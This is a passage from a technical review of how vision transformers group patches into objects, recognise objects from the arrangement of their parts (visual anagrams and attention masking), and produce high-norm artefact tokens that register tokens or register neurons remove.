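| Linear | $w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b$ |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sum_i w_i x_i y_i + b$ |
| Full quadratic | $x^{\mathsf T}W_1^{\mathsf T}W_2\,y + b$ |
| Pointwise | $\sum_c p_c(x)\,p_c(y)$, with $p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b)$ |

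The pointwise probe predicts the class or identity of each patch and then checks whether the two predictions match. For the other three probes, a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. In the full quadratic probe, $W_2$ is $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped, which makes the score the same for $(x,y)$ and $(y,x)$.

An invented example with two-number tokens shows how the probes differ. Dog A has a head patch (3, −1) and a tail patch (−1, 3), and dog B has a head patch (1, −3) and a tail patch (−3, 1). Each patch's two numbers add up to 2 for dog A and −2 for dog B, so the sum identifies the dog. The quadratic score in the last column is $(x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)$ for patches $x$ and $y$.

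| Pair | Same dog? | Linear score | Dot product | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A head, A tail | Yes | $2w_1+2w_2+b$ | −6 | 4 |
| B head, B tail | Yes | $-2w_1-2w_2+b$ | −6 | 4 |
| A head, B head | No | $4w_1-4w_2+b$ | 6 | −4 |
| A tail, B tail | No | $-4w_1+4w_2+b$ | 6 | −4 |
| A head, B tail | No | $b$ | −10 | −4 |
| A tail, B head | No | $b$ | −10 | −4 |

A linear probe must give positive scores in the first two rows. Those scores average $b$, so $b$ must be positive, but the last two rows require a negative $b$. The dot product fails too, because the two heads resemble each other more than a head resembles its own tail. A diagonal probe can't solve the example with any weights, because it never multiplies the first number of one token by the second number of the other. The full quadratic probe gets every pair right.

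Attention scores have the same form, because each is the product of a query and a key:

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y) = x^{\mathsf T}W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K\,y$$

A head in the next layer could therefore use a quadratic IsSameObject signal directly to attend to patches of the same object. In two middle layers of DINOv2-Large, Li and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 and 0.20 between the probe's scores and the next layer's attention weights, which is weak evidence that heads do this.

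### Accuracy and depth in different models

The researchers trained the probes on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, the full quadratic probe beat all the others. In the conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues report these best results, with depth running from 0 to 1:

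| Model | Accuracy (%) | Depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 0.13 |

Another version of the paper assigns the last three scores to different models, with 84.2% for CLIP, 82.9% for MAE and 76.3% for the supervised model. However, its appendix describes MAE as close to the baseline, which agrees with the table above.

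The probe avoids about 64% of the baseline's errors in DINOv2-Large but only 14% in MAE. Since the models share most of their architecture, the architecture alone doesn't produce a strong signal of which patches belong to the same object. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objectives. Matching crops in DINOv2 rewards features that stay consistent for an object across crops, CLIP's captions name objects, and ImageNet labels at least identify the main object in an image.

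Differences in input size and training data confound this comparison, though. DINOv2 processed each image whole at 518 pixels, whereas models with a lower input size processed it in smaller crops. CLIP, for example, received 224-pixel crops, so its attention had less context.

The signal can weaken again in late layers. In a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2-Large separated the objects, but the last layers grouped the red cars together. Identical patches differ only in position, and a patch's coordinates became harder to read around layer 21 of 24. The researchers suggest that DINO training removes position from the output because it rewards features that are the same wherever an object appears.

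### What happens when the signal is shuffled

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used the quadratic probe to extract a "binding vector" from each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image and retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the result.

| Share of vectors shuffled | Class segmentation (%) | Instance segmentation (%) | DINO loss |
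|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

They also did the opposite, using the true outlines to give all patches of an object the average of their binding vectors. Instance segmentation rose to 37.02%, and class segmentation fell slightly to 43.59%. The gain in instance segmentation is small for an intervention that supplies information about the correct answer.

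The shuffling damages something useful, but a probe can partly solve its task by recognising classes, so its binding vectors probably also contain class information. The comparison has no control that shuffles an equal number of random directions. Li and colleagues write that their evidence on the training loss "falls short of demonstrating a causal link to downstream task performance".

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for the components that create the signal. They trained quadratic probes on images of two identical blobs, then scrambled the patches of each blob to break its outline. In MAE, the best accuracy was 99.0% on intact blobs and 87.3% on scrambled ones, so a continuous outline helps but isn't the only clue. They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when it continues a curve. Removing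 the five most sensitive heads before a given layer often reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. They call these results "somewhat preliminary", and they measured the effect of removing heads only on the probe.

### The signal weakens with distance

A high average accuracy can hide failures on distant patches, because two patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate changes with the distance $d$ between two patches of one object, and fitted

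$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability on COCO photographs fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fit gave $\lambda \approx 5.5$ patches and a floor $c \approx 0.43$, so the part that depends on distance halves about every 3.8 patches. CLIP showed a similar decline. In MAE, the signal was too weak to measure a decline.

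If binding has a limited range, it should fail on large objects. On pairs from the same object, accuracy fell from 97.5% for objects covering 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those covering at least 64. Distance explains most of this drop. In DINOv3 on ADE20K, the probability for patches less than 3 apart was 0.74 at every object size.

Neighbouring objects of the same class cause another failure. The probe correctly separated two objects 12 to 13 percentage points less often if they belonged to the same class. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance, so the limited range can't fully explain it. Singal links the gap to the floor $c$, which would then reflect shared class more than shared identity. A simple threshold on cosine similarity produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points.

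The probe also grouped parts with their wholes, joining a mug's handle to the mug as readily as it joined two patches of the mug. This may partly reflect the training labels, which count the handle as part of the mug. Partial occlusion made no clear difference once Singal matched the objects for size.

The decline with distance may come partly from the probe. Singal trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, but didn't match their distances. Distant patches in photographs usually lie on different objects, so if the tokens reveal position, a good probe should give more distant pairs lower same-object scores. Singal found the decline with three kinds of probe, but trained all of them on the same sort of pairs. Training on distance-matched pairs would test this explanation.

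### Telling apart two objects of one class

In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same class. They matched the pairs exactly for distance and direction, so neither class nor relative position could distinguish them. Without this matching, closeness alone reached an AUC of 0.79 on COCO, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested whether the similarities and attention weights inside eight ViTs already separated the matched pairs, without training a probe.

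In DINOv2 on COCO, cosine similarity between residual-stream tokens scored only 0.565 at identifying patches of the same object, while the attention weights of the best head scored 0.738. The best heads in MAE and DINOv3 both scored 0.765, compared with 0.625 for the supervised model.

MAE does very well here and on identical blobs, but poorly in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Singal. One likely reason is that many pairs of patches from different objects in ordinary scenes also differ in class, so models that represent classes clearly score better on those tests. The supervised model's relatively good score in Li and colleagues' work may therefore come more from recognising classes than from binding.

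The heads that separate objects well follow a simple pattern. Patches of one object tend to attend to the same region of the image, even when the patches look different. Sabri and colleagues call the average position of this attention the patch's "address":

$$\mu_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the position of patch $j$, and $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the attention from patch $i$, rescaled to sum to 1 over the image patches. In photographs of several people, comparing the addresses of different body parts in DINOv2 separated the people with an AUC of 0.935, while the similarity of residual-stream tokens gave 0.651. Two identical zebras also had different addresses at layer 10 of 12. Some late heads can therefore still distinguish duplicates, although Li and colleagues' probe could no longer do so near the end of a larger DINOv2.

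To test what determines where the head attends, the researchers edited queries in 215 scenes. In each scene, they took the query of a patch on person A and replaced the part that favours particular positions with the same part from a patch on person B. On a scale from −1 (all attention on A) to 1 (all on B), the head's average moved from −0.50 to 0.22. Edits of the same size in other directions left it at −0.49. Two later heads shifted slightly but still favoured A, so the edit redirects one head without changing which person the rest of the network assigns the patch to.

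### Comparison with human judgements

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. The researchers trained a small network on about 30,000 similar examples to answer the same question from the two patch tokens in a model's last layer. Another network predicted the students' reaction times, which indicate how hard each judgement was. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and human times, divided by 0.42, the correlation between the times of two halves of the group.

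| ViT-B model | Correct judgements (%) | Match with reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| MAE | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 70.6 | 0.59 |

MAE again does better than the supervised models. The students also responded more slowly when two dots on the same object were further apart, but their accuracy only fell from 92% to 90%. Distance slowed the students down, whereas in Singal's measurements it lowers the probe's estimate that the patches belong together. But the students' dots were only about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle apart, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do across a very large object.

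### Proposed and tested remedies

Li and colleagues suggest improving binding through new training objectives or small changes to the architecture, but they test neither. Adeli and colleagues tested an objective by fine-tuning the last layer of two supervised ViTs and two convolutional networks. The models learned to classify ImageNet images while also matching DINOv3's Gram matrix, the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches. Correct same-object judgements rose by about 8 to 18 points across the four models, with no loss of ImageNet accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

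For the two ViTs, the match with human reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Copying DINOv3's CLS token instead brought no improvement, so the gain comes from the relations between patches. The method repairs grouping, but it needs a teacher model that already groups well, and the researchers didn't test whether it helps with tasks such as counting.

Slot attention, a more explicit remedy, adds a small set of vectors, called slots, that compete for the patches so that each slot comes to represent one object. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) gave language models either slots or ordinary DINOv2 patch tokens and trained them to answer questions about images. With the language model Vicuna-7B, patch tokens scored 63.1% on the question set GQA, compared with 56.8% for the best slot methods.

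The slots also separated objects less well than an IsSameObject probe on the patch tokens, but the probe had been trained on outlined objects and the slots had not. A fairer comparison kept the slots' grouping and replaced each slot vector with the average of the DINOv2 tokens in its region. For FT-DINO, one of the slot methods, this raised the score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, from 1,436 to 1,614, so the slot vectors had lost useful information. With the original slot vectors, increasing the number of slots from 7 to 144 raised the score only to 1,453.

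Better grouping may not require a new module. Sabri and colleagues clustered the patches of an unmodified DINOv2 by the position-related part of their queries. On COCO images with several objects of one class, these clusters scored 0.615 for agreement with the true objects, where 1 is perfect. Clustering the final patch tokens scored 0.289, and SPOT, a trained slot model, scored 0.356. The query-based clusters often had inaccurate edges and split up the background, so they don't yet replace a segmentation model.

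## Recognising an object by the arrangement of its parts

A model can correctly group the patches that belong to an animal and still identify the animal mainly by its fur. Such local evidence is often enough on ImageNet. BagNets are convolutional networks whose units each cover a window at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, so they can't relate a head on one side of the picture to a tail on the other. They still reach 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3% accuracy, respectively.

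People don't always need the overall arrangement either. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut pictures of everyday objects and animals into square tiles and shuffled them. With a 3 by 3 grid, people kept 96.5% of their original accuracy and a ViT kept 93.0%. With a 6 by 6 grid, people kept 76.3%, CLIP 75.8% and the ViT 63.6%. Relying on the parts is therefore a failure only when they can't identify the object without their arrangement, and ordinary photographs rarely test for that.

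### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) created pairs of images in which both images consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged in a different order on a 4 by 4 grid. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The researchers made these "object anagrams" with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Here the model estimates the noise twice per step, once for the image as a wolf and once for the rearranged image as an elephant. If $z_t$ is the unfinished image and $\Pi$ puts its pieces into the second order, the combined estimate is

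$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\ \text{wolf}) + \Pi^{-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(\Pi z_t,\ \text{elephant})$$

where $\Pi^{-1}$ returns the second estimate to the first order. Each step thus moves the same pieces towards both animals. The prompts ask for black paint on a grey background in every case, so colour gives little away.

There are nine possible animals and 72 pairs. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model $f$ names both animals correctly:

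$$\mathrm{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

$x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two images of pair $i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their labels. Both answers must be right because a model that ignores the order of the pieces gives the same answer to both images. If that answer is always one of the two animals, the model gets half of the individual images right, but its CSS is zero. Guessing independently among nine animals gets both images right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72.

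### Similar accuracy, different scores

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained models, including these:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CSS (%) | Pairs correct out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.38 | 2.78 | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | 55.08 | 1.38 | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | 61.28 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 76.35 | 23.61 | 17 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 74.96 | 77.78 | 56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.11 | 44 |

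SigLIP, which like CLIP learns from images and captions, is slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ViT but solves more than three times as many anagrams. The two models have nearly the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from training. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the best training objectives make a model relate local parts to the whole. For example, DINOv2's student often has to match its teacher from a smaller crop, and a caption often describes more than any single crop contains.

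The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because SigLIP chose its answer by comparing the image with text descriptions, whereas the supervised ViT used its ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class scores reduced to nine. Black paintings may also be less familiar to a model trained on photographs. But according to the paper, models with a low CSS can classify single anagrams, so the style alone doesn't explain their failure. Scores on a new set of 1,440 pairs correlated with the original scores at 0.99, so the small number of pairs in the original set isn't a serious problem.

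A model might also take a shortcut by recognising the short edges that form where two pieces meet. The BagNets' windows can straddle these joins, yet their scores are close to chance. That rules out clues up to 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a piece. A model could still recognise, say, a head formed by two neighbouring pieces and ignore the rest.

### Why preferring shape to texture barely helps

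The usual test of shape recognition uses images whose shape and texture indicate different classes. Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images, for example, might combine a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People classify these images by shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 classifies them by texture in 70 to 80% of cases. Three training methods raise the preference for shape, but Doshi and colleagues found that they barely change the CSS. The first repaints the training images in random styles so that texture no longer predicts the class. The second, adversarial training, makes a model resist small deliberate changes to its input. The third keeps only the strongest activations in each layer.

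A model's measured preference for shape over texture can rise without any improvement in shape recognition. Suppose a model names the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and neither in 20. The preference is the proportion of shape answers among the 80 that name either one, which is 25%. If training makes the model worse at texture, so that it names the texture in only 10 images but still names the shape in 20, the preference rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

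Doshi and colleagues showed a related effect by changing only the test images. With the conflicting texture removed from the background, the same models appeared much more shape-biased, and the increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted images. Burgert and colleagues also object to texture in the background and question the name "texture bias". In their tests, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they shuffled small tiles. They conclude that the model relies mostly on local shape.

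The three training methods were tested on convolutional networks, so the result may not carry over to ViTs. Across all 86 models, CSS and shape preference correlate at 0.64. Some models score high on both, but raising shape preference doesn't reliably raise CSS.

### Limiting attention one layer at a time

To find where recognition depends on exchange between distant patches, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 ViT-B/14 at a time and left the other layers unchanged. The model divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. The distance between two patches is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them:

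$$d(t,t') = |\text{row}_t-\text{row}_{t'}| + |\text{col}_t-\text{col}_{t'}|$$

In the "inside" condition, a patch may attend only to patches within a radius of 1 or 2, including itself. In the "outside" condition, it may attend only to patches beyond that radius. The CLS token's attention is unrestricted in both conditions, so it can still collect information from the whole image.

| Radius | Patches available "inside" | Patches available "outside" |
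|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 256 | 251 of 256 |
| 2 | 13 of 256 | 243 of 256 |

These counts are for patches away from the image border. A piece of an anagram is between four and five patches wide, so the inside mask mostly confines a patch to its own piece.

Restricting attention to nearby patches in the middle layers greatly reduced the CSS. The same restriction in early or late layers reduced it much less, so the score forms a U when plotted against the masked layer. The cosine similarity between the final CLS tokens of the masked and unmasked runs followed the same pattern. Blocking attention to only the nearby patches made little difference at any depth.

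Doshi and colleagues infer that early layers process patches locally, middle layers reinterpret them in context, and late layers combine the results. The low point of the U is good evidence that the middle layers matter, but the two high ends are weaker evidence of what the outer layers do. If a mask is applied in an early layer, later layers can still carry the missing information between patches. A mask on patches in the last layer can't change the final CLS token, because there is no later layer to pass the altered patches to it.

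The inside mask affected the supervised ViT-B/16 less. It solves only 17 pairs without a mask, so it could lose fewer, but its CLS token also changed less, which supports the view that it relies less on distant patches. The single-layer test covered only these two models. They differ in training data, objective and patch size as well as in CSS, so the comparison can't show that exchange between distant patches explains the difference in their scores.

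### Masking many layers in deeper models

A large model may make up for the loss of one layer, so the researchers also masked many layers together in the small, base, large and giant versions of DINOv2 and in the supervised ViT-B/16. They blocked exchange beyond a radius of 2 in all layers either before or after a chosen layer, and compared the final CLS token with the one from the unmasked model. In every DINOv2 model, the similarity between the two tokens changed most steeply as the chosen layer moved through the middle of the network.

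The steepness of the two curves is better evidence than the point where they cross, which Doshi and colleagues also cite. The curves would have to cross in almost any network. The curve for masking earlier layers starts near 1, because little is masked, and falls as the mask grows, while the other curve runs the opposite way. They would meet in the middle even if every layer contributed equally. The evidence from steepness concerns the CLS token in general, however, because the published curves for this test don't show CSS.

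### What the masks can and can't prove

The masks change the computation, so they provide stronger evidence than attention maps do that the middle layers need information from beyond a patch's neighbourhood. Doshi, Fel and colleagues go further in *When Models See Wholes* (2026), calling these layers "causally indispensable" for recognising the arrangement.

The inside mask removes about 95 to 98% of the patches a token could attend to, while the outside mask removes only 2 to 5%, so the inside mask could be more harmful simply because it removes more. It also forces attention onto a few tokens, producing averages that later layers never received in training. A fairer control would compare keeping 13 neighbouring patches with keeping 13 patches chosen at random from across the image.

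*Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation* used a different kind of mask, and its results suggest that this control matters. It kept only some of the attention links and found that local links alone preserved performance 7.6 times better than random links alone. The effect also depended heavily on the task. Removing 75% of the links worsened classification by 7% and image generation by 274%. These results don't contradict the anagram result, because ordinary tasks may need little information about arrangement.

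Comparing the CSS with accuracy on ordinary photographs under the same mask would also help. If both fell equally, the middle layers would be important for recognition in general rather than specifically for arrangement.

### From shared pieces to shared category

Another experiment avoids masks and follows the representations from layer to layer. Doshi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two images in three kinds of pair, with 60 pairs of each:

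| Pieces | Animals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | A wolf and an elephant from one anagram |
| Different | Different | A wolf and an elephant from separate anagrams |
| Different | Same | Two wolves from separate anagrams |

In EVA-CLIP G/14, a very large caption-trained ViT with a CSS of 77.78%, the images with shared pieces are the most similar in the early layers. Just after the midpoint, two images of the same animal begin to stand out, and later they become the most similar. By the last layers, sharing pieces has no effect on similarity. In ResNet-50, which has a CSS of 16.67%, images with shared pieces remain the most similar throughout.

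The masking experiment found the change in the same place, although the two experiments used different ViTs. The contrast with ResNet-50 is harder to interpret because the two models differ in almost every respect. Across all models, those with a higher CSS tend to show a stronger effect of the animal's category in the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and a weaker effect of shared pieces (−0.70). These correlations are partly expected, because a model that names both animals correctly must separate them somewhere. The shift shows how the successful representation develops, but not which components produce it.

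*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides separate evidence that shape information is strongest in the middle layers. The researchers trained linear probes on 25 ViTs to tell whether a patch belonged to the main object or the background. When they replaced all the textures in the test images, the probes worked as well as before on several models, but noticeably worse on most models trained only to recognise ImageNet classes. The probes were more likely to classify a region as part of the object if it was convex or surrounded by another region. Separating an object from its background requires less than solving an anagram, because an outline can be enough without knowing how the parts fit together.

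### Keeping track of position

To use an arrangement, a model has to retain where the parts are. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares how a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 do this. If $f_\ell^{(p)}(x)$ is the token at position $p$ after layer $\ell$, its positional part is

$$\mu_\ell^{(p)} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f_\ell^{(p)}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,p}\big[f_\ell^{(p)}(x)\big]$$

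The first term averages the token over images, and the second averages it over both images and positions. The difference depends on where the patch is but not on what any particular image shows.

In DINOv2, the positional parts of the tokens keep the layout of a two-dimensional grid through all 12 layers, whereas in the supervised ViT the grid has collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. The content of DINOv2's tokens, meaning what remains after subtracting position, also changes more with depth. The researchers propose that DINOv2 recognises whole shapes better because it keeps the grid while enriching the content. That is plausible, but they compared only two models and didn't test whether restoring the grid in the supervised ViT improves its CSS.

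Results from models with a different position encoding support the same conclusion. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) supplies position in every attention layer, not just at the input. It rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so their dot products reflect the offset between two patches. In Doshi and colleagues' tests, supervised ViT-B/16 models with different versions of RoPE had a CSS of 48.6 to 52.8%, compared with 23.6% for the standard model and 38.9% for a model with another form of relative position embedding. Some of the gain with RoPE could come from other differences in training, but it is far larger than the gains from training models to favour shape over texture.

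The same group has tried to discourage local shortcuts directly. In *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Doshi, Fel and colleagues trained a convolutional network alongside a BagNet and penalised it for learning similar features. On handwritten digits whose colour also revealed the answer, the convolutional network was still 42.6% accurate after they shuffled the colours, while the BagNet fell to 10%, which is chance. They haven't shown that the method works for ViTs or photographs.

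### Limiting what attention may pass on

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, built the restriction into training instead of imposing it on a finished model. The limit applies to the amount of information and not to distance. Murphy used ViT-Tiny, with 12 layers of three heads each, and placed a bottleneck after each of the 36 heads. The bottleneck turns a head's update $\Delta$ for one patch into a noisy code $z$, and the model decodes $z$ before adding the update to the residual stream. Training minimises

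$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta\sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\Delta)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where the sum covers all heads and patches. The second term measures how far the code departs from pure noise, which carries no information and costs nothing. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A larger $\beta$ makes communication more expensive.

Murphy trained the models on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes. The approximate figures below follow from the gains that Murphy reports:

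| Information passed by attention | Accuracy (%) | Loss compared with the ordinary ViT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, attention removed | 69.2 | 9.0 |
| About 1 nat per ten patches | 70–71 | 7–8 |
| About 1 nat per patch | 72–73 | 5–6 |
| Unpenalised ($\beta=0$), bottlenecks in place | about 77 | about 1 |
| Ordinary ViT | 78.2 | – |

Removing all exchange of information between patches lowers accuracy by only nine points, so a ViT can classify most of these images by classifying patches separately and pooling the results. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether a model uses the arrangement of an object's parts, as the anagrams show.

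A tight limit also makes the model easier to study, because fewer heads pass on a meaningful amount of information: only one at $\beta=10$, four at $\beta=4$, 14 at $\beta=1$ and all 36 at $\beta=0.01$. The single head at $\beta=10$ is in the last layer and seems to signal that a patch resembles others in the image. When Murphy pasted copies of a patch into 4, 16 and then 64 other places, the head's message changed more each time. At $\beta=10$, the model therefore passes on information about something closer to a repeated texture than to an arrangement of parts.

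The bottlenecks let researchers control communication, but they don't fix shape recognition, and Murphy didn't measure the CSS. It is unknown how much information attention must carry before a model can solve anagrams. A later version of the work, *Transformers as Communication Systems*, extends the method to self-supervised training, the kind that produced DINOv2's high score.

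## Artefact patches and the register tokens that remove them

In many ViTs with unrestricted attention between patches, a few patches of plain background, such as sky or wall, end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, and later layers attend heavily to them. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described these high-norm tokens and proposed the first repair in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They noticed the problem because DINOv2 did badly with LOST, a method that finds objects in unlabelled photographs by comparing patch features, although the original DINO had worked well with it.

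### What happens to the background patches

In the 40-layer "giant" DINOv2, most patch tokens have a length below 100 at the output, but 2.37% exceed 150. The two groups begin to separate around layer 15, and the long tokens appear only after the first third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six model sizes and found long tokens only in the three largest. The affected patches closely resemble their neighbours in the input image, so they add little information of their own.

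The researchers used linear probes to find out what a single token contains:

| Probe target | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Bird species (% correct) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Aircraft model (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

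High-norm tokens have lost much of the information about their own patch but hold more about the whole image than ordinary tokens do. Their advantage in classifying images is large for birds and aircraft but only about three points on ImageNet. A patch of empty sky doesn't show which model an aircraft is, so attention must have brought that information in from elsewhere in the image.

Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models reuse redundant patches to store and process global information. As a result, the model loses local detail that segmentation needs, and the CLS token's attention map shows bright spots on the background instead of the object. The same process might be harmless if it happened outside the image.

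### Retraining with register tokens

The first repair gives the model a separate place for global information. A register token is an extra vector that enters the first layer along with the patches and the CLS token. Its starting value is learned and the same for every image, and the model discards it at the output. Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without four registers, which add less than 2% to the computation. DeiT-III is a recipe for supervised training, and OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP. The last column gives the share of VOC 2007 images in which LOST correctly located an object.

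| Model | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation (%) | Depth error (m) | Object discovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-III with registers | 84.7 | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8 |
| OpenCLIP with registers | 78.1 | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 84.8 | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4 |

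The high-norm patches disappeared in all three models, and the registers took over their role. A probe classified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy from the register of a DINOv2 model with one register, compared with 73.3% from the high-norm patches of a model without registers. Ordinary patches hardly changed, and the fault affects only a small share of patches, which may be why segmentation improved only slightly. LOST is more sensitive to the fault because it starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, so a single odd background patch can make it start in the wrong place.

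OpenCLIP is the exception, since removing its long vectors didn't improve object discovery. For this model, LOST used the value vectors inside attention. The artefacts were visible in the queries and keys but not in the values, so there was little to repair.

Registers have since become common. *ViT-5* (2026) proposes an updated ViT with four registers by default. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes image sequences, uses registers to exchange information between images and keeps the registers for later tasks instead of discarding them. But adding registers to a model that is already trained requires new training, which is expensive for the largest models.

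### Tracing the long vectors to a few neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the artefacts inside trained models. They worked mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, whose 12 layers they number from 0. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they recorded the length of the longest patch vector after the attention step and after the MLP in every layer. The length jumped after the MLP of layer 6. Only then did the CLS token begin to concentrate its attention on single patches, so the long vectors seem to cause the concentrated attention. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) also reports that attention to such tokens rises sharply over the layers in which they form.

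Jiang and colleagues use "neurons" for the MLP's 3,072 hidden units, not for its 768 outputs as Dorszewski and colleagues did. Apart from a constant term, the MLP adds to the token at position $p$ the update

$$\Delta(p) = \sum_{n} a_n(p)\,w_n$$

where $a_n(p)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at that position and $w_n$ is a fixed vector of output weights. At the longest patch in each image, fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were consistently very active, while most of the others stayed near zero. The same neurons were active at all the other high-norm patches too.

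To find such "register neurons" automatically, the researchers use a short algorithm:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose vector is longer than a threshold, which is 75 for OpenCLIP.
2. In each image, average the activation of every neuron over the marked patches. Do this for all layers up to a chosen limit, which is layer 5 for OpenCLIP.
3. Average the results over all images.
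4. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, ten in the case of OpenCLIP.

The algorithm searches only up to layer 5, before the layer where the vectors become long. Some neurons in these earlier layers already respond at the positions where long vectors will appear, and changing them also changes the activations in layer 6. The model therefore starts selecting the positions before the vectors become long, so a repair aimed only at the layer with the sharpest jump in length would start too late.

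High activations show only a correlation, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether the neurons control the artefacts. They picked a patch at random, copied each register neuron's highest activation to it and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the CLS token's attention moved to the chosen patch, and no other patch had a long vector. By choosing several patches, they could arrange the artefacts in the shape of a heart.

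The same procedure failed with randomly chosen neurons, even when they received the register neurons' high activations. The output weights probably explain the difference. The register neurons' output weights are unusually large in a few of the 768 dimensions, so a handful of active neurons can make a vector very long.

In DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers, the jump comes after the MLP of layer 17, and controlling it required 45 neurons. The two models thus share a mechanism, although it operates at different depths.

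### Moving the activations to an added token

The training-free repair uses the same intervention but moves the activations out of the image. Jiang and colleagues add one token $r$, filled with zeros, and change every register neuron as follows:

$$a'_n(p) = \begin{cases}\max_q a_n(q) & \text{if } p = r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

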